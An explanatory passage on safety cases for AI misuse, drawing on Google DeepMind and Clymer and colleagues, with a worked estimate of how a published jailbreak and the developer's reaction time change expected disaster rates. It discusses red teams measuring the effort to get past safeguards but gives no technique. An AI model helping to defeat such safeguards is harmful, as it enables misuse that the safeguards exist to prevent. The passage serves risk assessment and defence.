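Where developers can't prove that a system is safe, they can make what engineers call a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptably low. A British defence standard, quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. To build the argument, developers divide a broad claim into smaller, testable ones.

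Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm. Filtering the training data could support such a case, but OpenAI could hardly make one for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, where SecureBio found the model highly capable. When a model is that capable, the developer needs a control case, which argues that the safeguards keep the risk low despite the model's abilities.

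*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, works through a control case for an imaginary developer. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates how many people would make that effort and how much harm would follow, and compares the result with a limit set in advance. The developer has to keep updating the estimate after release, since a new jailbreak can change it suddenly.

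The case also depends on how fast the developer can react. Clymer and colleagues assume one month, which they call an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's conservative estimate of its reaction time. Suppose 500 people a year want to misuse a model, 2% of them are determined enough to defeat its safeguards, and one in 5,000 of those who succeed causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 0.002 a year. If someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can use, all 500 can defeat the safeguards and the rate rises to 0.1 a year. One month at that rate adds about 0.008 expected disasters, as many as four years at the original rate.

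These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have trouble finding better ones. Red teams can measure the effort, but nobody knows how many people want to build a biological weapon or how likely they are to finish. A safety case still lets critics see which estimate the conclusion depends on and challenge it. In this example, a developer that repaired jailbreaks in a week instead of a month would remove about three-quarters of the added risk.

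A safety case covers one use in one environment, so a developer needs a new safety case when a model moves from research to public release. A research model mainly has to be contained, but anyone who uses a public model can try to jailbreak it. Reviewers of a public model would need to know how long the red teams tried to break it, what access they had, and whether the attackers considered in the safety case could put in more effort.
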